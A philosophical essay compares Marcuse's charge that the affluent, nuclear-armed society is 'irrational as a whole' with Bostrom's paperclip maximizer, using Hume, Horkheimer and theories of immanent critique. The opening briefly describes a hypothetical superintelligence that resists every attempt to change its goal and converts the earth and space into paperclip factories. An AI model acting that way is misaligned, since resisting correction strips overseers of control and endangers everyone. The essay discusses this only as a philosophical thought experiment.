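# Marcuse's "irrational as a whole" and the paperclip maximizer

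## What it means to call something rational

Rationality is the quality of thinking and acting for good reasons. People call beliefs, choices, persons and sometimes whole societies rational, and they do not always mean the same thing by it. This ambiguity matters for two descriptions, one from 1960s social philosophy and one from the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Each describes something that works extremely well but that many readers would hesitate to call rational.

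In *One-Dimensional Man*, Herbert Marcuse (1964) described a prosperous society under the threat of nuclear war. It becomes "richer, bigger, and better" while it sustains the danger, and its preparations for war make life easier for many of its members. Marcuse called this society "irrational as a whole". In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a machine far cleverer than any human whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists every attempt to change that goal and turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

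Marcuse's phrase "irrational as a whole" may not explain what is wrong with the paperclip maximizer. The society he describes contains people who want to live and flourish, and the way it works endangers both their lives and their flourishing. The maximizer, however, achieves its goal. If it is also irrational, the reason must be something other than a frustrated purpose, most likely the judgement that a universe of paperclips is not worth having. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether reason can support a judgement of that kind.

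Marcuse (1898–1979) was a Frankfurt School philosopher who worked in exile in the United States after the Nazis came to power and later supported the protest movements of the 1960s and 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023) describes the school as a loose tradition of Marxist thinkers that began at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt and combined philosophy with social science in the hope of freeing people from domination.

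### Judging means and judging ends

Suppose someone decides to give up smoking. It would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and to spend less time around other smokers, and irrational to do nothing. Way uses this example in *Instrumental Rationality* to introduce the most familiar kind of rationality, which is useful because it assumes so little. A friend who points out that the smoker still buys a packet every morning needs to know only that the smoker has decided to quit, and need not have any opinion about whether smoking is bad. Instrumental rationality is skill in choosing effective means to ends that one takes as given.

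Whether the smoker ought to stop is often still a question about means. He wants to stop in order to live longer, and perhaps he wants to live longer in order to see his grandchildren grow up. Eventually this chain reaches a final goal, something he wants for its own sake. A critic who asks whether that goal is worth pursuing needs substantive rationality, which applies to ends as well as means.

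Hardly anyone denies that instrumental rationality is part of acting rationally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) presents the dispute as being over whether it might be all there is to acting rationally. If it is, then a cruel man who chooses his means well and has no conflicting desires makes no mistake of reason, however bad he is, and being rational does not by itself bind him to morality.

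Even the modest principle is hard to state. "If you have an end, take the means to it" fails when the means are wicked or crazy, because, as Way observes, one ought not to take them. A natural repair is to add "or else give up the end", but then one needs a way to choose between the two. Means-end reasoning can settle the choice if the end clashes with other things the person wants. Otherwise, someone has to judge the end itself.

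### Can reason judge an end?

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reasoning alone cannot move anyone to act. Some reasoning traces relations between ideas, as arithmetic does, and some traces causes and effects in the world. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt or go to market, not because arithmetic itself moves him. Similarly, learning that one thing causes another doesn't move a person who cares about neither. Hume thought people are moved by their hopes and fears, which he calls passions, and that reasoning only directs the resulting impulse.

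Hume concludes that reason cannot hold back a passion either, because only a contrary impulse could do that, and reason has none of its own. This is why he writes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

He adds an argument about truth. A belief represents something, so it can get that thing wrong. A passion, according to Hume, represents nothing. A man's anger no more refers to some further object than his thirst does, or his being more than five feet tall. It therefore cannot be false, and for Hume nothing can be contrary to reason unless it can be false. (This is probably the step to resist. Anyone who thinks that fear presents its object as dangerous, or that desire presents its object as good, will say that passions do represent things and can misrepresent them.)

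For Hume, a passion can be called unreasonable in only two cases: when it depends on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads someone to choose means that will not produce the end. Even then the fault lies in the belief. A man who longs for a fruit will stop longing for it once he is convinced that it has no taste. Where there is no such error, there are no rational grounds for judging the passion. Hume writes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, or to prefer what he himself admits is his lesser good.

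Hume does not recommend any of this. He thinks people feel that reason forbids it because some passions, such as benevolence, love of life and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. Something in us does recoil from the man who would let the world be destroyed to spare his finger a scratch, but Hume thinks it is a calm passion.

Two centuries later, Max Horkheimer (1947), in *Eclipse of Reason*, treated a view much like this as the symptom of a long historical change. Horkheimer directed the Frankfurt institute, and his book supplies much of the vocabulary behind Marcuse's. He suggests that an ordinary man, asked what "reasonable" means, will say that reasonable things are useful things. Horkheimer calls this subjective reason. People who reason this way fit means to purposes they "more or less" take for granted, and when they do consider the purposes, they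 ask only whether those purposes serve the survival or advantage of the person or the community.

Objective reason, by contrast, judges ends. Horkheimer finds it in Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and German idealism. These philosophers held that the world has a rational order in which human beings and their aims have a place, and that a life is more or less reasonable according to how well it fits that order. They regarded the skilful choice of means as one limited part of reason, and cared more about questions such as what the greatest good is.

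Once only subjective reason remains, Horkheimer argues, there is "no reasonable aim as such". Two aims can be compared only as means to some third aim. To say that justice is better in itself than oppression comes to sound like saying that an egg is better than milk. Horkheimer gives the example of powerful economic groups that find it useful to abolish majority rule and set up a dictatorship. If they have a real chance of success, then by the standard of subjective reason they would be foolish not to try. The only objection one could raise is that the plan might endanger their own interests.

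Horkheimer's argument is about what we lose by accepting the subjective view, and the view could still be true. A follower of Hume could reply that people fight dictators because they love freedom and hate cruelty, and that these passions have never needed reason to justify them. Horkheimer's best answer is probably his treatment of Bertrand Russell, who held that ethical judgements are neither true nor false, yet insisted that he would see what is horrible as horrible. Horkheimer admires this inconsistency. He says that someone who really believed the theory would have to regard the evil he sees as an illusion. That goes too far, since a Humean can be sincerely horrified, but the Humean still has the uncomfortable problem that he cannot say the dictator has overlooked anything. Horkheimer concedes that the old concepts sound mythological today, and a reader who wants objective reason back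 still needs to hear why it is true.

Substantive rationality does not require all of that metaphysics. (Horkheimer compares his pair of terms to the "functional" and "substantial" rationality of the sociologist Max Weber's school.) Someone can believe that there is reason to relieve pointless agony whatever anyone wants, which would make its relief an objective end, without believing that the cosmos ranks all beings in a hierarchy. They still have to explain how reason recognises objective ends, which Hume thought nobody could do.

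Computer scientists have mostly avoided this dispute by talking about intelligence instead. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) reports that the field tends to call a system intelligent when its decisions maximize the chance of achieving a goal, and notes that this "instrumental conception" is one definition among several. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) deliberately uses a narrow definition. By intelligence he means something like instrumental rationality, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and he claims that more or less any level of it could be combined with more or less any final goal. He avoids the word "rationality" in stating that claim because some philosophers use it to mean more than this, and he leaves open whether a fully rational agent would also have to be sensitive to "objective reason". A writer can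 therefore describe a highly intelligent paperclip-making machine without siding with Hume.

### Four questions

A critic who calls a person, a plan or a society irrational can mean one of four things: its means are ineffective, its aims are inconsistent, the whole defeats one of its own purposes, or its end is not worth having.

A man buys a step counter because his doctor has told him to get fitter. He sets himself a target of fifteen thousand steps a day and meets it by pacing the hall during telephone calls, getting off the bus two stops early, and walking round the kitchen at eleven at night if he is short. His means are effective. His aims about steps are also consistent, since he always prefers more to fewer and has no competing plan to rest. Then his knee begins to swell, but he keeps walking on it, and the late laps make him sleep badly. By spring he has met his target every day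 but is less fit than when he started, so his routine as a whole has defeated the purpose for which he bought the counter.

Hume could also call this man unreasonable, because if the man believes that walking on a bad knee is making him fitter, he has chosen insufficient means for his end. Asking whether the whole is rational is, in a way, asking about means again, but for the entire arrangement instead of each step in it. The question deserves separate mention because each step can be rational when the arrangement is not, so someone who checks only the steps will find nothing wrong. It also requires no view about which ends are good, since the critic can judge the arrangement by the man's own wish to be fit.

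Another man has the same habits and the same swollen knee, but he never cared about fitness. He wants the number on his wrist to be as high as possible for its own sake, and he accepts the swelling and lost sleep that come with it. The earlier criticism doesn't apply to him, because the walking defeats no purpose of his. Anyone who still thinks he is making a mistake has to say that a high number on a wrist is not worth a ruined knee, or not worth wanting at all. Hume would let the critic dislike this preference and try to change it, but not call it contrary to reason.

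Neither of Hume's two complaints is about inconsistency, and he even allows a person to prefer what he acknowledges is his own lesser good. Later theorists of choice also require preferences to be consistent. If someone prefers walking to cycling, cycling to swimming and swimming to walking, no ranking can capture his preferences, and these theorists count that as a failure of rationality even if all his beliefs are true. But requiring a person's aims to fit together does not tell him what to aim at, and the man who lives for the number easily meets the requirement.

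### Internal and external criticism

The two men with step counters call for different kinds of critic. Internal critics judge something by purposes it already has or professes, while external critics apply a standard from outside. Stahl (2013), in *What is Immanent Critique?*, gives a political example of each. A country's foreign policymakers may see themselves as protectors of human rights while the country's actions disregard those rights. A critic who points this out is using the policymakers' own standard. A critic who measures modern social practices against the Bible's moral teaching is using a standard that many of those involved do not accept.

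The two kinds of criticism have nearly opposite weaknesses. The external critic seems to need access to some objective moral truth, and he must still explain why the people he criticises should care about it. The internal critic does not have this problem, but he can criticise much less, because some people do evil without being inconsistent. Exposing an inconsistency also does not settle which side of it should change. The foreign ministry could start respecting human rights or stop talking about them. The man with the swollen knee could rest it, or he could say that he no longer cares about fitness and has come to like the number. If he means it, he has fully answered the internal critic, even though he is no better off.

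Frankfurt School writers have generally wanted something in between, which they call immanent critique. The critic looks for standards that belong to a practice even though the people in it don't live by them or fully acknowledge them. A critic might say that counting steps belongs to the practice of looking after one's body, so the man who wants only the number no longer understands what he is doing, whatever he says. According to Stahl, a defender of this method has to explain how a standard can exist in a practice when neither behaviour nor belief displays it, how a critic could find out what it is, and, as the man with the step counter could well ask, why it should give anyone a reason to change.

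Marcuse's own position also falls in between. He writes that his analysis has to proceed from "outside" both the productive and the destructive tendencies of modern society, but also that it must rest on "the capabilities of the given society". A society's capabilities are different from its purposes, since a rich country may be able to abolish most drudgery without ever having promised or wanted to. Marcuse therefore has to either find in the society a purpose that it has betrayed or explain why it ought to use an ability that it has wasted.

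## Marcuse's charge against the affluent society armed for war

Marcuse opens *One-Dimensional Man* by asking whether the threat of an atomic catastrophe that could wipe out the human race also protects the forces that keep the danger going. He was writing mainly about the United States of the early 1960s, though he saw similar tendencies in the Soviet Union. People on both sides worked to prevent a nuclear war, but he thought they hardly ever looked for its causes in their own way of life because the threat from the other side and the need to be ready for it were so obvious.

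Military spending also created jobs and kept up the standard of living. Marcuse quotes a published conversation about the labour movement from 1963, in which a speaker remarks that a union will have trouble convincing missile workers that their employer is bad when the union and the employer are both lobbying for bigger missile contracts. Everyone involved has sensible reasons. The worker wants to keep his job, the company wants the order, and both can say that the country needs defending. To the people living in it, society as a whole seems to be "the very embodiment of Reason".

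Marcuse still calls this society "irrational as a whole" for three reasons. Its productivity destroys the free development of human needs and faculties. Its peace rests on the constant threat of war. Its growth depends on suppressing real opportunities to ease the struggle for existence, within nations and between them. A few pages later he adds that misery continues in the midst of unprecedented wealth, and that people have surrendered their thoughts, hopes and fears to the decisions of those in power.

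Marcuse calls such things contradictions. He takes the word from Hegel and Marx, and uses it for a conflict between what something is and what it has the capacity to become. He does not mean a pair of statements that cannot both be true, since a country can be rich and still have hungry people in it.

This makes the charge depend on history. A poor society that works its people to exhaustion may have no alternative, and Marcuse accepts that people had to labour before they could reduce labour. In his view, an industrial society becomes irrational when its success in mastering nature makes a better way to live possible and it carries on as before. He believed that automation was bringing that moment close, because machines could soon meet everyone's vital needs while necessary work shrank to a marginal part of the day. Calhoun reports in *Foreword*, his introduction to a collection of essays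 on Marcuse, that Marcuse's friend Raya Dunayevskaya, a Marxist writer, tried for years to talk him out of the idea that automation could be the basis of utopia. If she was right, the society was wasting less than he supposed, and the charge is somewhat weaker.

### How comfort absorbs opposition

Earlier critics of capitalism could point to a group with every reason to want it gone, which for Marx was the industrial working class. Marcuse thinks that by 1964 the workers of the most advanced countries no longer played this part, because they shared their employers' interest in keeping things as they were. The worker and his boss enjoy the same television programme and visit the same resorts, and the typist is as attractively made up as her employer's daughter. He concludes that people throughout the society now share the needs and pleasures that keep the existing order in place, not that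 classes have disappeared.

Under these conditions, efficiency and a rising standard of living keep people compliant without terror. Marcuse calls the result a "comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom". He acknowledges that it is a good way of life, much better than before, and that anyone who rejects it risks real economic and political disadvantages for no visible gain. A person who refuses to go along therefore looks neurotic. He even grants that an attack on the welfare state in the name of abstract freedom is "hardly convincing", since people who are happy with the goods and services that the administration hands down to them seem to have little reason to insist on different institutions.

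Marcuse's argument is thin as sociology. He admits that he rarely gives specific references, and says perhaps the most telling evidence is an hour of television or AM radio a day for a couple of days, commercials included. He calls his claims hypotheses and warns that he wavers between two of them in the book: that the society can hold off fundamental change for the foreseeable future, and that forces exist which may break it open. Calhoun thinks Marcuse almost always exaggerated how completely society had closed itself to change, and finds it surprising that such a bleak book helped inspire the hopeful protests of the 1960s. Another critic, Paul Mattick, asked whether consumer capitalism had satisfied workers so fully and whether economic crises had really stopped mattering.

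In the book's last pages, Marcuse describes people whom comfort has not absorbed, mostly because they have never had much of it. They are the unemployed and people persecuted for their race, who go into the streets unarmed to ask for the most elementary civil rights, knowing they will face dogs, stones and bombs. But the charge of irrationality doesn't depend on complete absorption, because a society can waste its capacity to make life better whether or not anyone objects.

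### Whose needs are they?

Marcuse argues that most people's acceptance of the affluent society does not make it less irrational, because the system that delivers the goods also shapes people's desire for them.

Marcuse holds that the needs for food, clothing and a decent place to live have an unqualified claim to satisfaction. He calls many other needs false because particular social interests impose them on people to hold them down, and they perpetuate "toil, aggressiveness, misery, and injustice". He puts most of the prevailing needs in this category, including the needs to have fun, to consume in line with advertisements, and to love and hate what others love and hate. Satisfying a false need may feel wonderful, but he calls the resulting condition "euphoria in unhappiness".

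This definition must distinguish false needs by what they lead to. If a need were false because it came from outside the person, nearly all needs would be false, since Marcuse himself says that society has always shaped human needs beyond the biological level. He also says that liberation replaces one system of conditioning with another. A taste for string quartets comes from outside just as a taste for tail fins does. Anyone who condemns a need because it perpetuates misery and injustice has to hold that misery and injustice are bad, which is a judgement about ends.

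Even a follower of Hume could accept part of this criticism. Hume allowed critics to call a desire unreasonable if it rests on a false belief, as it does when people want what they have only because they wrongly think nothing better is possible. Marcuse often seems to have this in mind, as when he says that most people in the affluent society "cannot imagine" a qualitatively different life. It is less clear what he would think of people who vividly imagined such a life and still preferred the hi-fi set and the split-level home.

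Marcuse's official position is that individuals must ultimately decide for themselves which of their needs are true, and that no tribunal may decide for them. But he adds that their answer counts only when they are free to give it, and that people indoctrinated "down to their very instincts" are not free. He can therefore treat people's complaints as evidence against the society and their contentment as evidence of how thoroughly it has worked on them. He needs a way to recognise a free answer without relying on whether it agrees with his own.

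The nearest he comes is a thought experiment in chapter 9, in which all advertising and all the indoctrinating media suddenly stop. Marcuse thinks people would fall into a "traumatic void" where they would have the chance to wonder and to think, and their aspirations and fears might change a great deal. He calls the example fantastic and admits that living through it would be an unbearable nightmare. It is at least the right sort of test, because nobody can say in advance what people would want afterwards.

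However, popular approval doesn't make a defence policy a good way of staying alive, so it helps the defender's case less than the defender hopes. A majority can approve of a policy that is going to get it killed. The critic can make this point without a theory of false needs.

### The new car

Marcuse's examples are more modest than his vocabulary. In chapter 9 he imagines riding in a new car and enjoying its beauty, shine, power and convenience. Then he realizes that it will soon deteriorate and need repair, that its beauty is cheap, its power unnecessary and its size idiotic, and that he will not find a parking place. One of the three big car corporations decided all this. He feels cheated, because he believes someone could build a better car for less money.

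His annoyance does not last. He tells himself that the other guy has to live too, that wages and taxes are too high, that turnover is necessary, and that "we have it much better than before". His annoyance and enjoyment merge into "one rather pleasant feeling".

This car serves the manufacturer's end well and the driver's poorly. The driver wants a car that lasts, but the manufacturer hopes to sell him another in a few years. Building a car that appeals to buyers in the showroom and then wears out on schedule takes considerable skill. Marcuse makes the general point in chapter 2, arguing that advertising and planned obsolescence have become basic costs of production, and that producing this waste requires the relentless use of advanced techniques and science.

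The driver's excuses may all be true. Car workers do have to live, and Marcuse agrees that life has become more comfortable. But the last excuse is that life is better than it was, while the complaint was that somebody could have built a better car, so the driver can be right about the improvement and still have been cheated.

The same thing happens on a walk in the country. Marcuse describes birds, sun, soft grass and no smell of gasoline, until the path turns and comes out on a highway among billboards, service stations and motels. The walker realises he was in a national park. He is grateful to the government, because without it hot dog stands would have been built there long ago, and again he thinks things are much better than before. He does not ask why everything outside the park has to look like the highway.

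A defender of the car industry could answer that people are free to buy a sturdier car but evidently prefer a shiny one. If people who know what each option costs would still choose a new model every three years over a plain one that lasts fifteen, the car doesn't defeat any purpose of theirs. Marcuse would then have to rely on the argument about false needs, despite its difficulties.

### War games and fallout shelters

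In chapter 3 Marcuse discusses SAFE, a war game that the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, had described in its newsletter. Players from RAND and the Air Force formed a Blue team and a Red team and sat around maps in separate basement rooms, "somewhere under the Snack Bar". A Game Director gave each team its objectives and budget. In the sample game Blue had to keep a force that could strike back, to deter Red from attacking, and Red had to achieve superiority. Menus on the walls listed about seventy weapons and other items for the teams to buy. The Game Director could start a war without warning to measure how effective their forces were. When the game reached the year 1972, the teams buried their missiles and sat down together for coffee and cake.

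The players are practising a very pure form of instrumental rationality. They receive an objective and look for the best way to reach it within a budget. Marcuse dislikes the newsletter's cosy tone and thinks that in such an atmosphere "the calculus takes care of conscience". A military planner might reply that mistakes with real missiles are unforgivable, so it is better to make them in a basement game. That seems fair but incomplete. The newsletter also mentions that the game cannot represent negotiation effectively. The teams can choose among some seventy purchases, but they cannot properly practise negotiation, which might make those purchases unnecessary.

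Marcuse writes in chapter 2 that even "the most insane calculations are rational", and gives the example that the deaths of five million people are preferable to the deaths of ten million. The calculation is correct, because a planner who cannot prevent a war but can halve the number of dead ought to do so. But the arrangement that forces the planner to choose between these outcomes is insane.

He finds the same pattern in discussions of fallout shelters. One Christian minister declared that using all available means to keep a neighbour out of one's bomb shelter does not contradict Christian principles, and another said that it does. Marcuse asks who is right but does not answer. He thinks both positions serve the same politics, presumably because anyone arguing about who may enter a shelter has already accepted the bombs.

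Shelters return later in the book as merchandise. In chapter 4 Marcuse cites an advertisement from 1960 for a "Luxury Fall-Out Shelter" and a $1,000 model with carpeting, Scrabble and television. In chapter 10 a civil defence headquarters displays a deluxe shelter that doubles as a family room until war breaks out. He calls such achievements "perfectly rational in terms of the existing order", and he is right about that. If a family expects a war that it cannot prevent, a shelter makes sense, and two weeks in a shelter with Scrabble are better than two weeks without. (He also remarks that the shelter business seems not to have been so good. Perhaps the public had made its peace with the bomb less fully than his theory implies.)

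The arms race is Marcuse's strongest case, because governments on both sides said they were arming to keep their people safe. Suppose each side would be in danger if it disarmed alone. Each then acts sensibly when it builds more missiles, but together they put everyone in more danger than if both had stopped. The arms race as a whole therefore defeats one of its own purposes.

Defenders of deterrence will say that the two sides had no way to stop the arms race together, and that fear of retaliation prevented a war. Marcuse concedes that the war of annihilation has not yet occurred. But he also claims that the society has come to depend on its enemy, who holds it together in peace as much as in war. The deterrent, he writes, "also serves to deter efforts to eliminate the need for the deterrent". In his view, using prosperity to keep people obedient requires an enemy, though prosperity itself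 does not. If he is right, peace was a real possibility that powerful groups had a motive to overlook, but Marcuse asserts this more than he shows it.

### Technological rationality

*Some Social Implications of Modern Technology* (Marcuse, 1941) had already used the example of a motorist to explain how sensible people come to stop asking such questions. A man driving to a distant place chooses his route from a highway map. Towns, lakes and mountains appear to him as obstacles to bypass. Signs and posters tell him what to do and think, and even point out the beauties of nature. Someone has built a parking space where the view is broadest, and giant advertisements tell him when to stop for refreshment. All of this is for his benefit, safety and comfort, and he gets what he wants. He will do best if he follows the directions, and a driver who insisted on his freedom of action would be a crank.

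Marcuse's example is fair, since compliance in this case is "not only perfectly rational but also perfectly reasonable". It is also slightly odd, because the motorist has presumably chosen his own destination, and Marcuse is worried about people who have not. In large-scale industry, a person's liberty extends only to finding the best means to "a goal which he did not set". Marcuse calls the machines and big organisations of industry the apparatus, and he thinks that working within it teaches people to equate being reasonable with fitting in. A driver loses very little by fitting in, but a person loses more when he approaches his job, his politics and his country's wars in the same way.

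This is technological rationality, a way of thinking that treats everything as material to control and organise efficiently. Marcuse contrasts it with an ideal from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when the champions of individualism held that a rational person works out for himself how to live and rejects whatever free reason cannot justify. He calls the surviving form of that ideal critical rationality, which "accuses social injustice in the name of individualistic society's own ideology". This criticism is internal because society itself declared that individuals should think for themselves, then made it inconvenient to do so.

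In 1941 Marcuse still regarded machinery itself as neutral. He wrote that it could promote liberty or authoritarianism, abundance or scarcity, and he gave Nazi Germany as an example of a highly efficient economy that worked for oppression and continued scarcity. By 1964 he no longer thought machinery was neutral, and chapter 6 of *One-Dimensional Man* gives an explanation that goes back to the beginnings of modern science.

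For Aristotle and his medieval followers, natural things had ends of their own. An acorn's end was to become an oak, so anyone who knew what an acorn was also knew what it meant for an acorn to do well. The science of Galileo's time described nature in measurable quantities, which don't show what a thing is for. Marcuse writes that this quantification of nature "separated the true from the good, science from ethics".

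People went on talking about the good, but once values have no place in the objective world, they come to seem subjective. Marcuse says that they may keep a higher dignity and still count for less in the real business of life, and that by the standards of scientific reason even peace and justice "remain matters of preference". He adds that this suits the established order, because when humanitarian and religious ideas are only ideals, nobody is surprised that business and politics contradict them, and people can honour them without changing how they act.

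If nature has no ends of its own, it can be used for any end. A computer can serve a capitalist or a socialist administration equally well, and a cyclotron (a machine for accelerating atomic particles) can serve a war party or a peace party. Reason also becomes an instrument for any end, as Horkheimer had already complained. Marcuse thinks this apparent neutrality has a political effect, because somebody has to supply the ends, and in practice the existing society supplies them.

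Marcuse also makes a bolder claim, that the aim of control belongs to scientific method itself. He relies on the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who argued that geometry is an idealised form of the practical work of measuring land, and that scientific concepts still reflect the outlook of such work. Marcuse infers that science in a pacified world would arrive at "essentially different concepts of nature" and even establish different facts. He gives no example of such a concept or fact, and it is hard to think of one. He denies that he wants to bring back a physics that explains nature by purposes, and he says that modern science has far greater objective validity than anything before it.

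This history has a gap that matters for the rest of Marcuse's argument. Physicists do not find purposes in acorns, but this does not show that nothing is objectively worth pursuing unless we also assume that only science can discover what is objectively true. Marcuse presents that assumption as a symptom of the age, yet he also rejects the traditional alternative, saying that no revival of Aristotle or Thomas Aquinas can save the situation. He therefore looks for his standard in what a society is able to do for its members.

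### If a humane existence is not the purpose

Early in chapter 6, Marcuse sums up his charge by writing that the apparatus "defeats its own purpose" if its purpose is to create a humane existence. If this is not its purpose, he adds, "its rationality is even more suspect".

The first half of this is internal criticism, so Marcuse has to show that the apparatus really has such a purpose. He says in chapter 2 that the society's "supreme promise" is an ever more comfortable life for an ever-growing number of people, but that is the promise it has done most to keep. His case is stronger for peace and freedom. The society's leaders also profess these aims, and if he is right about the arms race and the shaping of needs, the way the society works undermines them. It remains unclear who is supposed to have the purpose. Car companies, unions and air forces have many aims, and "a humane existence"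 may not be the aim of any of them.

Suppose a spokesman for the apparatus admits that nobody ever intended a humane existence. The aim was growth and military superiority, and the apparatus is achieving both. This admission defeats the internal criticism that the apparatus has betrayed its own purpose, just as the man who cared only about his step count escaped internal criticism. Marcuse replies that such an apparatus would be even less rational. Since the spokesman has disowned the humane purpose, Marcuse must mean that growth and military superiority are not worth sacrificing a humane existence for, and that a rational arrangement would aim at something better. The second half of the charge is therefore external criticism, and it depends on substantive rationality.

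Marcuse has already built a judgement of this kind into the word "rational". At the end of chapter 5 he uses it to describe thought and action "geared to reduce ignorance, destruction, brutality, and oppression". By that definition an arrangement that spreads brutality is irrational however well it meets its own goals. A reader who uses the word for skill in choosing means will feel that he has changed the subject, and he cannot prove her wrong just by defining the word differently.

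Another defense of the second half is that its standard may come from the people who live under the apparatus. Even if the apparatus has no humane purpose, they want to stay alive, and most of them would rather not spend their lives on pointless work. Marcuse says that the need for change belongs to the society as a whole, "for every one of its members". This defense works well for the nuclear danger, which threatens something nearly everyone wants, but much less well for the car and the carpeted shelter, because there his complaint is that people's wants already suit the apparatus too well.

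After these two sentences, Marcuse concedes, "But it is also more logical", and explains that inhumanity was part of the humanising project from the beginning. He seems to mean that an apparatus that never aimed at a humane existence would at least have no conflict between its aim and its results. Removing the humane purpose would therefore make the apparatus more consistent but, in his eyes, less rational.

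## The peaceful society Marcuse uses as his standard

Marcuse can call an efficient society irrational only by comparing it with something better. He limits the comparison to what the society could become with the resources it already has, because any real society looks bad beside a perfect one. He calls this better condition the "pacification of existence", by which he means reducing toil, misery and conflict as far as those resources allow, so that people's needs and faculties can develop freely.

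Marcuse admits that the phrase conveys his meaning "poorly enough", but he gives some details in the last two chapters of *One-Dimensional Man*. Machines would do most of the necessary work, but people would still have to do the rest. Marcuse accepts Marx's remark that "labor cannot become play". Central planners would organise the supply of food, clothing and housing, which he regards as a technical job, and people would decide for themselves what to do with the surplus and with their own lives. They would have quiet and privacy, which he says only the very rich can now afford and even they don't use. There would be fewer people, and they would treat animals less cruelly.

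They might also own less. Marcuse thinks the standard of living in the richest countries is a poor model for anyone who wants peace, and he proposes to reduce "overdevelopment". In *Herbert Marcuse in 1978* (Malinovich, 1981), a conversation published after his death, he denied ever having said that a free society had to be a society of abundance. When Malinovich asked what would happen if the oil ran out, he said people had to choose between a free society and a comfortable, rich one "at the expense of freedom". He expected alienated labour, in which people cannot develop their own abilities, to shrink considerably but never disappear.

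Marcuse's peaceful society is a fairly modest utopia, which helps his argument. Shorter working hours and fewer missiles are physically possible, but he still has to explain why a society ought to want them.

### Two value judgments

In his introduction, Marcuse says that "value judgments play a part" in the standards a critic of society can use, and he gives two. The first is that human life is worth living, or at least that people can and should make it so. The second is that a given society has specific possibilities for improving human life and specific ways of realising them.

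Most of the second judgment is a matter of fact. Whether a country could house everyone depends on its bricks, builders and land, and Marcuse says the critic has to argue for such possibilities on empirical grounds. He also requires that they express an "actual tendency" in the society, so the critic cannot pick just any attractive arrangement that is physically possible. The word "improving" does involve a value judgment, because somebody has to regard a housed population as better off than a homeless one.

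The first judgment is harder to argue for, and Marcuse offers little argument for it. He calls it the a priori of social theory, meaning the theory has to assume it before it can begin. He calls rejecting it "perfectly logical", but anyone who does so also rejects the theory.

Medicine similarly assumes that it is better to be well than ill. A doctor can discover which drug lowers a fever. But if a patient sincerely prefers to have the fever, she can't use medical evidence to change his mind, because his preference doesn't contradict any medical fact.

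Marcuse also claims that the first judgment underlies "all intellectual effort", which seems too strong. A pessimist can write a careful book arguing that life is not worth living. He may still think that writing the book is worthwhile, but Marcuse's claim requires much more than that.

The first judgment also doesn't fully support the use Marcuse makes of it. Parekh, in *Utopianism and Manicheism*, calls Marcuse's moral theory "somewhat tentative and inchoate", and reads him as deducing a universal right to a full life from the absolute presupposition that life is worth living. The deduction needs another step, because a slave owner could agree that human life is worth living, but only for people like himself, who have slaves. Marcuse plainly rejects this, since his standard for judging needs in chapter 1 is the best possible development "of all individuals". But "all" adds a third value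 judgment, that everyone's life counts, which he does not list with the other two.

### How to compare one society with another

In Chapter 8, Marcuse tries to make these assumptions more exact. He calls a society's way of organising work, nature and human relations a "project", because people could have organised them differently. The existing society is a project already carried out. A critic proposes another, and Marcuse offers criteria for deciding whether it is more rational than the existing one.

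First, the new project must fit the real possibilities open at the level of material and intellectual culture that the society has reached. A party that promised its voters eternal youth would fail here. (Marcuse himself mentions remaining eternally young as something that no valid concept of man can include.)

The project must then show a "higher rationality" in three respects. First, it must offer the prospect of preserving and improving civilisation's productive achievements, so a plan to return everyone to subsistence farming would not qualify. Second, it must explain the existing society's structure, basic tendencies and relations, so disgust with the present is not enough. Third, carrying it out must offer a greater chance of pacification, within institutions that offer a greater chance for needs and faculties to develop freely.

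Marcuse is thinking of the history of science. He says that Aristotle's physics was refuted on the basis of its own achievements, and that if communism ever refuted capitalism, it would do so by building on what capitalism had achieved. He can therefore call the refutation internal even though the critic compares the society with one that does not yet exist.

Suppose, however, that a government plans to conquer its neighbours and live off their labour. Its army is strong enough to do this, its factories will keep running, and its engineers will go on improving them. The ministers understand their own society very well, including the discontents that a victorious war would quiet. The plan meets every requirement except pacification. The others require a project to be feasible, productive and well informed, and a plan for permanent domination can be all three.

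Marcuse acknowledges that his notion of rationality "obviously" contains a value judgment, especially in the requirement about pacification. He adds that he believes "the very concept of Reason originates in this value judgment". In chapter 9 he supports the idea by quoting the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who held that the function of reason is "to promote the art of life". Whitehead explained this as an urge to live, to live well and to live better.

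Even if Marcuse is right about the origin of reason, a person who reasons brilliantly to cause misery may not be misusing it, because a faculty can come to serve purposes other than its original one. Counting may have begun with herdsmen who wanted to keep their animals, but a thief can count stolen sheep correctly. Marcuse also concedes that people have often used reason in ways that repressed the urge to live better or required excessive sacrifice to satisfy it. He therefore has to call this a failure of reason, which requires the value judgment he was trying to support.

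Marcuse's criteria differ from a simple appeal to history because he denies that success makes a project true. He holds that Galileo's science was true while the authorities still condemned it, and that fascism "remains false" even if it is gaining ground all over the world. He also does not decide in advance that his own side is right. He says the higher historical truth would belong to whichever of capitalism and communism offered the greater chance of pacification, and a reader could use that test against either.

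### Counting the hours

In chapter 9, Marcuse argues that pacification can be partly measured. One can calculate the least labour that would satisfy the vital needs of everyone in a society, and how well the society could care for the ill, the infirm and the aged. The "available range of freedom from want" and the possible reduction of anxiety can therefore be quantified.

In a hypothetical country, 100 million workers each work forty hours a week for fifty weeks a year, or 200 billion hours in total. It would take 120 billion hours to feed, clothe and house everybody, look after those who cannot work, and replace and improve the machines. The work on machines is included because Marcuse stipulates that meeting needs must not prevent the investment a society requires for its development. The other 80 billion hours now go into missiles, advertising and cars that fall apart. If the workers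 did only the necessary labour and shared it equally, each would work twenty-four hours a week, or three eight-hour days.

Employers and governments defend the forty-hour week as necessary. If the statisticians have done their work properly, that defense is false in that country, because people there would not starve if they worked less. Marcuse's complaint that a society demands toil it no longer needs would then rest on evidence and not just on his own tastes.

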